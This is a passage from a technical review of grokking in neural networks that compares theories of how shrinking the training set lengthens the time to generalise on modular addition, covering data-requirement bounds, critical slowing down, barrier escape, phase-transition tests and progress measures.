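Modular addition experiments usually use p = 97 or 113, not 10. Counting relations for ordinary addition in a large table would give a threshold of about 2.2p random examples. For p = 97, that is about 210 of the 4,753 entries, or 4.5%. Every number also has to appear in the training set, which takes about (p/2)·ln p random examples. The two requirements are similar at p = 97, but the second is larger in much bigger tables.

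So the 40% threshold is specific to the small table. For a table about the size of those used with transformers, the same theory would put the threshold several times lower, even though 40% looks similar to the fractions at which transformers start to struggle with modular addition. In transformers, the time to grok already rises steeply at 25–30% of the table, far above 4.5%.

λ_3 could still fall steeply above the threshold, but the form of the effective loss makes this unlikely. Removing examples at random removes relations of all kinds at about the same rate. The loss averages over the relations that are left, so the typical pull on each number stays the same. λ_3 falls only because chance leaves some numbers with fewer relations than others, and these imbalances are smaller in larger tables. At the p = 10 threshold, each number appears about four times in the training set. At p = 97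 it appears about 29 times with 30% of the table and 24 times with 25%. On a rough estimate, that cut would lengthen 1/λ_3 by only 10–25%.

The prediction changes if the loss sums over the relations instead of averaging over them. Each relation needs two training examples, so the number of relations is roughly proportional to the square of the training fraction r. Summing therefore multiplies the predicted time by an extra factor proportional to r^(−2), which grows by 44% when the training fraction falls from 30% to 25%. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues drop the division by |P| because it only rescales time. The proof there still holds, but the rescaling depends on the size of the training set, so it changes how quickly the predicted time grows as the data shrinks.

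An r^(−2) law would be close to Kataria's fitted exponent of −2.04 for perceptrons. The match may be a coincidence, because the theory gives no reason to prefer the sum over the average, and Kataria's networks learned modular tasks. Both versions predict a much less steep rise than Notsawo and colleagues fitted for modular addition or Power and colleagues measured on S5.

Liu and colleagues report λ_3 only for p = 10. Calculating it for larger tables would be easy, since p = 97 requires only the eigenvalues of a 97-by-97 matrix for each random training set. This would replace the rough estimate above with an exact curve for ordinary addition.

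Modular addition would also need a different effective loss. If the relations wrap around from p − 1 to 0, equal steps between vectors must return to their starting point. Only steps of length zero do that, so every number would have the same vector. Trained networks instead place the numbers on a circle. When two of these vectors are added, the direction of the total depends on the sum of the two numbers, but its length depends on their difference, so pairs with the same answer can have different totals. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring distance by how differently the decoder treats two totals. They also observed a circle forming as a transformer generalised on addition modulo 53, but did not derive a rate for its formation.

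### How many examples modular addition needs

Other researchers have proved results about modular addition itself, though mostly about how much data a network needs, not how long it takes to grok. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares how much data a network needs before and after it learns features, the internal quantities from which it computes its answers. Early in training, a wide network's weights can change so little that its features are effectively fixed. The network then acts as a kernel method, which learns only how to combine fixed features.

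Mohamadi and colleagues prove a lower bound for every kernel method that treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols. There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every p ≥ 2 and n < C·p² training examples, the expected squared error over the whole table is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. For such a method, relabelling the numbers in a table doesn't change how hard it is to learn, so learning addition is as hard as learning all the relabelled tables at once. A kernel method trained on n examples has only n coefficients to adjust, which is too few unless n is at least a fixed fraction of the table's p² entries.

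The theorem does not give a useful value for C. It also concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while giving the right answer its highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy but leave the proof to future work. The theorem therefore supports the idea that networks must learn features before they generalise, but it does not prove that their accuracy stays low until then.

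Once a network has learned features, it can manage with less. The upper bound applies to a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, whose width is at most a constant times p and whose largest weight stays below a constant. If this network gives the right answer on every training example a logit at least p above all the others, its error rate over the whole table is at most of order

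√(p^(5/3) / n)

up to logarithmic factors. The error is therefore small once n is well above p^(5/3), a share of the table that shrinks as p^(−1/3). Mohamadi and colleagues construct a network that meets these conditions, and in their experiments the largest weights did not grow with p, but they do not prove that training always finds such a network.

A stronger theorem covers a different version of the task, in which the network receives a, b and a candidate answer c, and outputs a number that indicates whether c is correct. A kernel method again needs a constant fraction of all p³ triples to generalize. A network at least 8p units wide needs only somewhat more than p² triples, provided it fits them exactly and its largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With n training triples, its squared error relative to always answering zero is at most of order (p²/n)·(log³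 n + log(1/δ)/p), with probability at least 1 − δ.

In Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, the requirement comes from what each hidden unit learns. Tian analyses a network with one hidden layer trained on squared error. At first the output layer fits the training answers using random features. Each hidden unit then changes its weights w to climb an energy function

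𝓔(w) = ½·‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X holds the training inputs, Ỹ holds the answers with their average subtracted, and σ is the unit's activation function. The energy is high when the unit's output is informative about the answer. Tian proves that if the unit squares its input, its weights have length 1 and the training set is the full table for an odd modulus M, every peak of this energy is a wave of a single frequency. These are the waves that make up the generalising circuit.

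Removing examples distorts the energy and can destroy the peaks. Tian's theorem states that a random training set of

n ≳ d²·M·log(M/δ)

examples preserves the peaks for features of dimension d with probability at least 1 − δ. The symbol ≳ hides a constant. For modular addition d is 1, so the required share of the table shrinks as log M / M. S5 also has features of dimension 4, 5 and 6, for which the factor d² raises the requirement by 16, 25 and 36 times compared with a one-dimensional feature.

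To test this, Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on tables of many sizes, with 20 seeds for each setting. As the table grew, the training fraction at which test accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 fell roughly in proportion to log M / M, as predicted. The pattern held for prime moduli, composite moduli and combinations of several smaller ones. These results support the scaling with table size, but the theorem does not fix the constant, so it cannot predict the threshold for any one table.

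Even fewer examples can be enough if the network uses sine as its activation function. Huang and Li (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that a sine network of constant width generalizes from about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, if it fits its training set as well as possible. Two hidden sine units can represent the rule exactly.

The bounds have different assumptions and unknown constants, so their values at a single p are not comparable. What can be compared is how the required share of the table changes with its size:

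| Source | Kind of learner | Examples, out of p² | Fall in the share from p = 97 to p = 997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Kernel method, low squared error | At least C·p² | None |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Learned features, large margin, bounded weights | About p^(5/3) is enough | 2.2-fold |
| Tian | Squaring units, peaks of the energy preserved | About p·log p is enough | 6.8-fold |
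| Huang and Li | Sine units, best possible fit | About p is enough | 10-fold |

The last column ignores the logarithmic factors omitted from the second and fourth bounds. Only the kernel result is a lower bound. The others guarantee that a certain amount of data is enough, but a network might succeed with less.

### Enough data, but how long?

These bounds don't cover the number of training steps. A network can have enough data to determine the rule and still take millions of steps to find it. Experiments also show that training can take longer on a larger table, even though the bound requires a smaller share of it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on 2·p^(5/3) examples for several values of p, which is 41% of the table at p = 113 and 26% at p = 433. Each training set was the same multiple of the amount in the bound, but the networks took more steps to generalise on the larger tables.

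A proof of how long grokking takes would have to cover the change from fixed to learned features, which is the source of the delay in several theories. Mohamadi and colleagues write that they do not yet know when a network makes this change. Tian leaves the transition times between learning stages to future work, and suggests, only as an intuition, that more data speeds up learning by making the peaks of the energy cleaner.

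With fewer examples, random distortions make up more of the slope that each hidden unit climbs. If researchers could calculate how much this slows the climb towards a single-frequency peak, they would have a growth law for modular addition, which the calculation of λ_3 does not provide. That law would also have to account for settings other than the dataset. When Tian started the output layer of a multilayer network at zero, training on scarce data took as little as a tenth of the usual time, for example 100 epochs instead of 1,000.

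The learning rate can change which solution a network reaches. For M = 127, Tian trained networks on 20% of the table, or about five times M·ln M examples. With learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the networks found single-frequency features. At 0.005, they reached memorising solutions with much higher energy. When both kinds of peak exist, small steps tend to keep a unit near a generalising peak, while large steps can carry it to a higher, memorising one, so training may not reach a generalising peak or stay there even when the data preserve it.

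The composition of the training set also matters. Tian proves that if every training example has the same answer, the highest peaks of the energy are memorising solutions, however many examples there are. This extreme case agrees with the small addition table, where one training set of seven examples can give full speed and another no progress.

A recent proof sets a time limit for a special starting point. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) study a network with one hidden layer, trained on modular addition with steps of fixed length. For large primes p and a random choice of training examples, they prove with probability at least 1 − 2/√p that the network generalises within a finite number of steps while its training loss stays within 5% of a chosen level. From the first step, the hidden features are good enough that a new output layer fitted to the training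 examples would generalise immediately. The network's own output layer does so only at the end.

This proof uses specially constructed starting weights, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do not prove that a network with ordinary random weights ever reaches such a state. In their experiments from random weights, with p = 31, all 20 networks generalised while the loss stayed nearly flat, and a refitted output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. But the theorem does not cover the time a network needs to form useful features, which may be what grows as data is removed.

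### Removing data after the network has learned

Ungrokking is a problem for the effective theory of Liu and colleagues. Their equations support Shah's objection that a network should keep a representation it has already learned. Suppose the numbers 0 to 3 already lie evenly along a line, and the experimenter removes all the examples except 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. The one remaining relation still holds, so the effective loss is zero and nothing moves the vectors. The theory explains why a new network could not find the line from these two examples, but not why a trained network would lose it.

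Something outside the effective loss, such as weight decay or a decoder that goes back to memorising, would have to push the vectors away. Tian's energy function already allows for this, because removing examples changes the energy itself and can remove the peak that held a hidden unit in place. The unit then climbs towards a memorising solution. The number of examples in the theorem is also plausible. At modulus 113, M·ln M is about 530, somewhat below the 800–1,000 examples at which Varma and colleagues' networks lost part of their accuracy. The theorem has an unknown constant, so the numbers can be compared only roughly.

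Shah also wrote that the representation account makes no prediction about semi-grokking. The effective theory does allow partial generalisation, since a training set can fix the positions of some numbers and leave others free. But it cannot produce the sudden recovery after a long plateau that Varma and colleagues saw in one semi-grokked run. If the data had left a number free, λ_3 would be zero and that number would never reach its correct position. The errors would have shrunk smoothly, without a plateau, if the data had fixed every number.

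## Slow dynamics near a threshold, and escape over a barrier

Physicists know two ways a system can change very little for a long time and then change quickly, as that semi-grokked network did. The two ways imply different laws for how the time to grok grows as training data shrinks.

In critical slowing down, the system moves slowly because the force on it is weak, not because a barrier blocks its path. If a quantity x returns to its resting value at a rate k, so that dx/dt = −k·x, the return takes about 1/k. At a critical point, where one solution stops being stable and another takes over, k falls to zero. The rate λ_3 in the effective theory behaves this way. If k shrinks as a power of the distance between the training fraction and its critical value, the time to grok follows the threshold formula, T ∝ (r − r_c)^(−ν).

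In barrier crossing, the memorising solution sits in a dip of the loss, and plain gradient descent would leave it there for ever. Random kicks have to carry the network over the rim. The average wait follows the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates:

T = T_0 · e^(h/s)

Here h is the height of the barrier, s is the strength of the noise, and T_0 is roughly the time between attempts.

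### A classifier with an exact critical point

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found critical slowing down in a model simple enough to solve. The model is trained on n random points in d dimensions, all with the same label, and gives each point x the score S·x + b, where S is a list of d weights and b is a number called the bias. (The task is a simplified version of telling two noisy clouds of points apart.) The right solution is to make b so negative that the score hardly depends on x. But if all the training points lie on one side of a plane through the origin, the model can also fit them by using S, and it then gets some new points wrong.

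A theorem published by Wendel in 1962 gives the probability that n random points lie on one side of such a plane:

P = 2^(1−n) · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n − 1. For four points in the plane, P is (1 + 3)/8, or one half. For 200 points in 100 dimensions it is also one half, but for 240 points it is only about 0.5%. In very large systems, P jumps from 0 to 1 at d/n = 1/2. With more than 2d examples the model always generalises perfectly in the end, and with fewer it never does.

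The delay appears when n is slightly above 2d. The weights S then settle at a finite but very large size. If the points are widely scattered, S reaches that size quickly, while b grows only with the logarithm of time. Accuracy on new points depends on the ratio of |b| to σ‖S‖, where σ is the scatter of the points. The model therefore fits its training set early, and generalises once |b| has become large relative to σ‖S‖.

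Beck and colleagues solved a version with only two training points. Write δ = 1 − 2d/n for the distance to the critical point. Close to that point, σ‖S‖ settles at about ln(1/δ), and after t steps b is about −ln(ηt/2), where η is the learning rate. The time for the loss on unseen points to fall to a given low level, divided by the time for the training loss to do so, is

T_unseen / T_train = 2 · e^(½·ln²δ)

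This ratio is 28 at δ = 0.1 and about 81,000 at δ = 0.01. It grows faster than any power of 1/δ.

Measuring accuracy instead of loss turns the same solution into a power law. Accuracy on new points reaches 95% when |b| is 1.64 times σ‖S‖, and 99% when it is 2.33 times as large. Putting in the two expressions above gives

T ≈ (2/η) · δ^(−1.64) for 95%, and (2/η) · δ^(−2.33) for 99%

These formulas assume a very large scatter. With less scatter, S takes time to grow, and the model reaches 95% accuracy in a finite time even at the critical point.

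If the formula for 99% also held for S5, with δ = 1 − r_c/r, the threshold r_c would have to be about 22% of the table to produce the rise that Power and colleagues measured, a factor of 5.4 to 7.6 between training fractions of 30% and 25%. A network trained on 20% of the table would then never grok, however long it trained.

The formulas also imply that a stricter accuracy cutoff makes the curve steeper. Raising the cutoff from 85% to 99% should more than double the exponent, but in Kataria's perceptrons it made the exponent slightly smaller. That counts against this mechanism, although Kataria's training fractions may lie too far above any threshold, and the 99% fit leaves out some runs.

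Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general happens near critical points, and that in modular arithmetic the training fraction plays the role of d/n. They do not claim that the critical point always involves separating points by a plane. In their model, unlike in the usual experiments, accuracy on unseen points rises from the start under plain gradient descent. To get a long stretch at chance level, they had to switch to the Adam optimiser and move d/n to 0.495.

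### Other solvable models give other laws

In an earlier paper on linear regression, Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2023) found a much gentler divergence. The critical point there is n = d, where there are just enough examples to determine the weights. In Beck and colleagues' summary of the result, the delay grows in proportion to −ln(1 − √(d/n)). They trace it to the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which sets the decay rate of the slowest part of the error and which falls to zero at the critical point. For a large random sample that eigenvalue is (1 − √(d/n))², so the slowest part alone would last for a time proportional to 1/(1 − √(d/n))². The overall delay probably grows less because few parts of the error decay that slowly.

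Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved an even smaller model. Positive examples lie to the right of a gap from −ε to ε, and negative ones lie to the left of it. The model learns only a boundary b. It classifies every possible example correctly once b is inside the gap, but it may get the whole training set right earlier, since there are usually no training examples right at the gap's edge. Training with squared loss pulls b exponentially towards a final position b_∞. Without regularisation, b_∞ is the average of the training inputs, and the delay is

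T = ln( (ε + x_min − b_∞) / (ε − b_∞) )

where x_min is the distance from the edge of the gap to the nearest positive example. The delay diverges, again logarithmically, as b_∞ approaches the edge.

The number of examples affects both x_min and b_∞. With more data, the nearest example lies closer to the gap and the average lies closer to zero, so the delay is usually shorter. More data also makes b_∞ more likely to fall inside the gap. With ε = 0.5, the chance rises from 73% with two examples of each class to about 97% with ten. The threshold therefore depends on which examples are in the training set, and is not a fixed dataset size. Models trained on the same examples have the same delay from almost any starting point, but the delay can vary greatly between samples of the same size. Žunkovič and Ilievski connect this model to richer tasks by showing how learning a local rule, such as a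 cellular automaton, can reduce to a classification problem of this kind.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, without relying on a critical dataset size. With enough features and examples, the model first fits its training set, but its error on unseen data stays large for a time before becoming as small as desired. The paper also proves a lower bound on this delay, and the delay becomes arbitrarily long as weight decay gets weaker.

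The simplest case, in which the right answer is always zero, shows why. With more weights than examples, the examples leave some directions untouched, and only weight decay, of strength λ, acts along them, as in Kim's weight-decay clock. If these directions cause an error E_0 at the start, the error falls to a level c after about

T = ln(E_0/c) / (2ηλ)

steps. The restoring force is ηλ, so the critical point in this model is at zero weight decay. Having fewer examples leaves more directions untouched and so raises E_0, but only inside the logarithm. It also lets the model fit its training set sooner, which lengthens the delay a little more.

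The models differ most in how much the time to grok increases when a little data is removed near the threshold. The last column shows this increase as the number of examples falls from 10% to 1% above the critical number.

| Model | Growth of the time | Where the number of examples n enters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, loss | e^(½·ln²δ) | δ = 1 − 2d/n | 2,400-fold |
| Beck and colleagues, 95% accuracy | δ^(−1.64) | δ = 1 − 2d/n | 38-fold |
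| Levi and colleagues | −ln(1 − √(d/n)) | d/n | 1.7-fold |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | −ln(ε − b_∞), near the edge | Average and nearest training example | Depends on the sample |
| Xu and colleagues, target of zero | 1/(ηλ) | Inside a logarithm | No critical number |

Near a critical point, the growth law therefore depends on which quantity slows down and on how the experimenter measures success. Nobody has derived either dependence for a transformer learning modular addition.

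### Grokking as condensation

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare grokking to vapour turning into water. They add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay, and train until the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. The probability of a hidden unit's weights is then proportional to e^(−A), where the "action" A is a function of how well the unit matches a useful feature, multiplied by a large number (the input dimension d, or the modulus p for modular addition).

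At first, this function has a single low point, where units ignore the feature. With more data or less noise, a second low point appears, where units match the feature. When the two points are equally low, some units have adopted the feature and others have not, much as droplets coexist with vapour. Physicists call such a change first-order because the system jumps to a new state instead of changing gradually.

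One of the two tasks in the paper is to learn a function with a linear and a cubic part. The transition then depends on a single combination of settings:

u = n²·σ_a² / (σ⁴·d·H)

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise, H the number of hidden units and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. With a cubic coefficient of −0.3, the transition comes at u ≈ 30.2. For 3,000 examples, 150 dimensions and 700 units, this corresponds to σ² ≈ 0.18, and an ensemble of 200 trained networks did start to learn the cubic part near that value. Since n and σ² enter u only as n/σ², halving the data has the same effect on u as doubling the noise.

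This theory gives the state that training eventually reaches, not the time it takes. But the action does imply a barrier. For modular addition, let x be the strength of one wave in a hidden unit's weights. Leaving out an extra penalty on large weights, the action before the transition is roughly

A = p·(x² − u·x⁴), with u = 2σ_a²p²/(H·σ⁴)

which rises to p/(4u) before it falls. A unit that has to climb this hill by chance would need a time proportional to e^(p/(4u)). The height grows as σ⁴. If removing data acts like adding noise, as it does in the cubic task, the height would grow as 1/n². However, the theory for modular addition assumes training on the whole table, so the training fraction does not appear in it.

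The barrier is also far too high to cross in any feasible number of steps. In the paper's numerical example, with p = 401, its height at the transition is about 10,000 once the extra penalty is included, which implies a wait of about e^10,000 steps. A network with these settings would have to find the rule another way, perhaps early in training, before its weights have settled into the distribution that the theory describes.

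To check that their transition goes with delayed generalisation, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths on 600 examples of the cubic task for 7 million epochs. In the narrowest networks, with 700 units, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly and then dropped sharply. They varied the width but not the number of examples, so the experiment does not show how the delay depends on data. The barrier is also in dispute. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) report in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* that Zhang and colleagues found no barrier of the kind this theory suggests, and proposed that networks relax slowly like glass.

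### A trap made on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner did measure waiting times. Their network has three layers and no nonlinear units, so it can only multiply its inputs by a matrix. The data contain two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. If the network has learned an amount q of a feature of strength s, that feature contributes

½·(q − s)² + (3λ/2)·q^(2/3)

to the loss. Near q = 0, the weight decay term rises more steeply than the error falls, so learning nothing about the feature is always a local minimum. Up to a critical strength of weight decay, there is a second minimum at which the network has learned the feature, and a barrier separates the two.

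Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs without getting stuck. To trap a network, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained it with weight decay just strong enough to erase the weaker feature, then lowered the decay from 0.361 to 0.32. The network went about 5,500 epochs without the weaker feature, then suddenly learned it. A network that had lost both features recovered them one at a time, over more than 10,000 epochs.

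Training on small batches produces random kicks because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. The noise strength s in the Arrhenius law is then proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so ln T should rise linearly with B/η. Over five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, a straight line accounted for 99.1% of the variation in ln T. This is weaker evidence for a barrier than it looks, because a time proportional to 1/η, with no barrier, would give about 91% on the same learning rates. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment did not test the predicted dependence on B.

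The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the network's 170 weights, which give it many directions to move in. But the correction they derive is proportional to the noise, so it becomes a constant in h/s and cannot change the slope. The calculated barrier is also doubtful. Solving their equation for s = 0.8 and λ = 0.32 gives a barrier of about 0.028, and a lower total loss for the state without the feature than for the state with it. By that calculation the network was already in the lower-loss state, so the equation does not describe the escape they observed.

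One of their runs does resemble ordinary grokking, with a gap between training and test error that closes abruptly after about 1,500 epochs. It used only 25 training examples and much weaker weight decay, 0.0025. The barrier in this run, calculated from the formula for the loss, is only about one hundred-millionth. The batch size was again 64, larger than the whole training set, so unless the batches repeated examples at random, every step used all the data and there was no noise to drive an escape. A more likely cause of the delay is that a feature with almost no weight in any layer also has almost no gradient, so it grows very slowly at first.

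The network did not memorise its training set in any of these runs, because a linear network cannot. Ersoy and Wiesner take this as a sign that grokking does not require memorisation. The lack of memorisation also means the experiments don't show whether a memorising solution in a transformer sits behind a barrier.

### What missing data would do to a barrier

If the barrier does grow as data shrinks, then under the Arrhenius law a modest increase in its height greatly increases the time to grok. Adding 1.7 to 2.0 to h/s multiplies that time by 5.4 to 7.6.

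How fast the time to grok grows depends on how the barrier height h varies with the training fraction r. If h rises by the same amount for each percentage point removed, the time grows exponentially. If h is proportional to 1/r, the time grows as e^(c/r), which is faster than exponential. Varma and colleagues also describe the measured growth as faster than exponential. With c fitted to a rise of 45% per point between 30% and 25%, cutting the training fraction from 25% to 20% would make the time 16 times longer. Fitted to the same rise, the time would become 30 times longer if h were proportional to 1/r², as the condensation theory suggests, and 9.7 times longer if it followed a power law.

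That flexibility is also a weakness, because one can choose an h(r) to fit any curve. The explanation can be tested only if someone measures the barrier separately. Neither Rubin and colleagues nor Ersoy and Wiesner measured how the barrier's height changes with the number of examples. In the linear network, the barrier depends on the strength of the feature, the number of layers and the weight decay. The number of examples affects only how accurately the sample reflects the feature's strength.

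An experimenter could measure the barrier in a transformer by repeating the learning-rate sweep at several training fractions. At each fraction, the slope of ln T against B/η estimates the barrier, after a correction for smaller steps slowing training. If the time to grok rises as data is removed but the slope stays the same, a growing barrier is not the cause.

### Grokking without noise

Much of the evidence on grokking comes from full-batch training, which has no sampling noise. With s = 0, the wait under the Arrhenius law is infinite, yet those networks still grokked. Small batches may add little noise once a network fits every training example confidently, because each example then contributes almost no gradient and the gradient varies little between batches.

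AdamW itself could supply the kicks, because it takes steps of finite size and can become unstable, which shows up as spikes in the training loss. Žunkovič and Ilievski found that such spikes coincided with sudden changes in how their cellular-automaton models represented the data. Rounding errors are another possible source. The strength of neither is known to scale as η/B, so if either supplied the kicks, the prediction for the waiting time would no longer apply.

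Weight decay could also free the network without kicks. As it shrinks the weights that store memorised answers, the dip that holds the network could become shallower and finally disappear, after which ordinary gradient descent would carry the network away. This would produce the same plateau and sudden jump as escape by kicks. The time to grok would then depend on how long weight decay takes to remove the dip, so that slow drift would determine the growth law instead of the Arrhenius formula.

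### A test for a true transition

Both pictures use the idea of a phase transition, which is strictly defined only for infinite systems. In a finite system, every change is at least slightly gradual. Physicists therefore compare systems of several sizes and check whether the change sharpens around one point as the size grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* applies this method to modular addition, with the modulus p as the size.

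The test needs a number that describes the state of the network's internal representations late in training. The paper uses

m = ln( variance in the five largest directions / variance in all the others )

which is large when the representation has condensed into a few directions, as it does when a network uses a few key frequencies. For each modulus and training fraction, it then calculates

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3·⟨m²⟩²)

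where the angle brackets denote averages over 50 seeds. If all seeds agree, U is 2/3, and it changes as they spread out. At a true transition, the curves of U against the training fraction should cross at the same place for every modulus.

The curves for addition crossed at a training fraction of about 39% (spread 0.057) in the broad sweep of 13 primes, and at about 42% (spread 0.019) in the follow-up with six primes up to 397. The crossing did not drift significantly with p in either sweep. The differences between seeds also peaked near the transition, and the peak grew with p. A power law fit that growth better than a curve that levels off. The advantage was 11.4 points in the broad sweep and 16.8 in the follow-up on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing fits. The paper concludes that grokking here is not a smooth crossover, but it tested only one simple curve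 that levels off.

It is still unclear whether the transition is first-order. In the broad sweep, the lowest value of U extrapolated to about zero for infinite p, which suggests a continuous transition. In the follow-up it extrapolated to −0.67, which is more typical of a first-order transition. U would be −0.67 if, for instance, a fifth of the seeds had condensed and the rest had m near zero. But coexisting states should produce two peaks in the distribution of m over seeds, and there was only one at each point examined.

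The limit of 40,000 steps makes these results harder to interpret. With 512 examples per step and 40% of the table used for training, a network passes through its data about 2,300 times when p = 149 but only about 325 times when p = 397, so the larger systems also had less training per example. If some seeds grok just before the limit and others would have grokked just after it, the cutoff will produce large differences between seeds that are unrelated to the final state. The paper analyses the state late in training and does not test how long networks take to grok.

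### Waiting times across seeds, and their response to noise

The distribution of waiting times could distinguish escape over a barrier from slow drift past a critical point. If a network has to escape over a single barrier, it is no closer to escaping after a million steps than when it arrived, so waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. One network in ten escapes within about a tenth of the average time, and one in ten takes more than 2.3 times the average. A network that drifts slowly past a critical point keeps making progress, so networks with the same training set and similar starting weights should finish at similar times.

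Existing measurements favour drift, at least when training data is plentiful. In the runs by Truong and colleagues, the delay varied by only about 20% between networks with identical settings, whereas escape over a single barrier would give a spread of about 100%. Escape over a series of barriers could also give a spread of 20%, because early and late escapes average out, but it would take about 25 equal barriers. The finite-size experiments could provide a much better test, since they include training fractions down to 15%, with 50 seeds on the same training set logged every 25 steps.

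Changing the noise gives a second way to test whether a network is drifting slowly or escaping over a barrier. Under the Arrhenius law, doubling the batch size doubles h/s, so a wait of 1,000 times T_0 becomes a million times T_0. A slow drift should take about the same number of steps as before. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 makes a drift take 20 times as many steps, while for barrier escape it also multiplies h/s by 20. In one of Truong and colleagues' sweeps, that cut made the time to grok about 120 times longer. For a barrier to explain the remaining factor of 6, h/s would have to be only about 0.1 at the higher learning rate and 1.9 at the lower one, and a barrier that low would hardly delay a network. This calculation is rough, because AdamW rescales its steps and its noise may not be proportional to η/B.

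Some of Varma and colleagues' results point the other way. Networks that had already grokked needed only about half as much data to keep a given accuracy as networks trained from scratch needed to reach it. Physicists call such dependence on history hysteresis. It is typical of first-order transitions, in which each state stays stable for a while after the other has become preferable. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point for the same reason. But slow training from scratch would also produce a gap between the two dataset sizes, and longer training would then narrow it. If a barrier separates the states and the training has no noise, the gap should stay.

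## Why the generalising solution is learned more slowly

Slow drift and escape over a barrier both describe a network that has already memorised its training set, so neither explains why memorising comes first. Varma and colleagues assumed that it does, giving memorising a head start in their two-circuit simulation. Other researchers have proposed explanations for the difference in speed, and these predict different effects of removing training examples.

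### Growth behind flat test accuracy

A network can be learning something useful even while its test accuracy stays flat for thousands of steps. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) argued this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* for parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of a few hidden bits are 1. On this task, training slowly strengthens the right solution while the loss and error hardly change. Nanda and colleagues credit that paper with the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden jump in performance.

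"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" defines two measures for modular addition. Excluded loss is the loss after the key frequencies are removed from the logits. Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves in a + b at those frequencies are kept. In the main run, restricted loss began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. The network already contained a partly working rule, but memorised answers outweighed it in the logits.

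Nanda and colleagues call the long middle stretch of that run "circuit formation" and the final drop in test loss "cleanup". The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Both loss measures depend on frequencies read off the finished network, so they could not be calculated in this form during training. Calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value avoids this problem, and it gave broadly similar curves.

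These measurements show that the rule keeps growing after memorisation, and it may start growing before then. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye followed one transformer of about 550,000 parameters as it learned division modulo 113 from half the table. Every non-zero number in this arithmetic is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two numbers subtracts their exponents. A network can therefore divide using waves over the exponents, just as it can add using waves over the numbers. The waves that the network eventually used had 1.5 times the average share of strength by epoch 25 and twice the average by epoch 40. The network did not fit its training set until epoch 55, and it generalised at epoch 95.

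In that run, the generalising circuit was growing while the network memorised, but it finished later. This is a single seed, and Song and Ye identified the winning waves with hindsight. The waves do matter, however. In ten trained networks, removing the four to nine strongest from the output layer cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, whereas removing the same number of other waves at random lowered it by about 0.01 percentage points.

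### Parts that are useless alone

Steady growth can still look like a long wait if its speed depends on how much has already grown. *Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves* (Jermyn and Shlegeris, 2022) describes how this happens in a circuit whose parts are useless alone. In modular addition, the input layer has to turn the numbers into waves of some frequency, and the output layer has to use waves of that same frequency. Training barely strengthens a wave that the output layer doesn't use, because that wave doesn't lower the loss. For the same reason, it barely strengthens output weights for a wave that the input layer doesn't produce.

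Let u and v be the strengths of two such parts. The circuit's strength is their product, w = uv, and W is the strength that the task requires. If the loss is ½·s·(W − uv)², gradient descent with very small steps gives

du/dt = s·(W − uv)·v

dv/dt = s·(W − uv)·u

Each part grows in proportion to the other. If they start equal, the product follows

dw/dt = 2s·w·(W − w)

and the solution is the S-shaped logistic curve

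w(t) = W / (1 + (W/w_0 − 1)·e^(−2sWt))

where w_0 is the starting strength. With s = W = 1 and w_0 = 0.001, the circuit takes 2.4 units of time to reach a tenth of its full strength, then only 2.2 more to go from a tenth to nine-tenths. A circuit with one adjustable part would reach a tenth after 0.1 units, because it starts at top speed. A third part makes the start slower still. With the same starting product and three equal parts, reaching a tenth takes about 8 units.

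Varma and colleagues used this mechanism to slow down one circuit in their simulation. Experiments that supply one of the parts in advance provide evidence that it also operates in real networks. Song and Ye report that when Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) gave a network a fixed arrangement of the numbers on a circle, it generalised immediately. The arrangement already contained the waves, so the other layers could use them from the first training step.

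*Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) sped up grokking by amplifying the slowly varying components of the gradient. This fits the idea that a weak but consistent gradient builds the generalising circuit. It would also fit most other accounts of slow learning, so it provides little evidence about whether the circuit's parts have to develop together.

The number of examples affects the equation through s, the strength of the push. In a simplified calculation by Song and Ye, the direct push towards each wave is proportional to the training fraction r. The wait would then be proportional to 1/r, and cutting the fraction from 30% to 25% would lengthen it by only a fifth.

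Weight decay can make the effect much larger. While the circuit is weak, write g for the push sW and λ for the strength of the decay:

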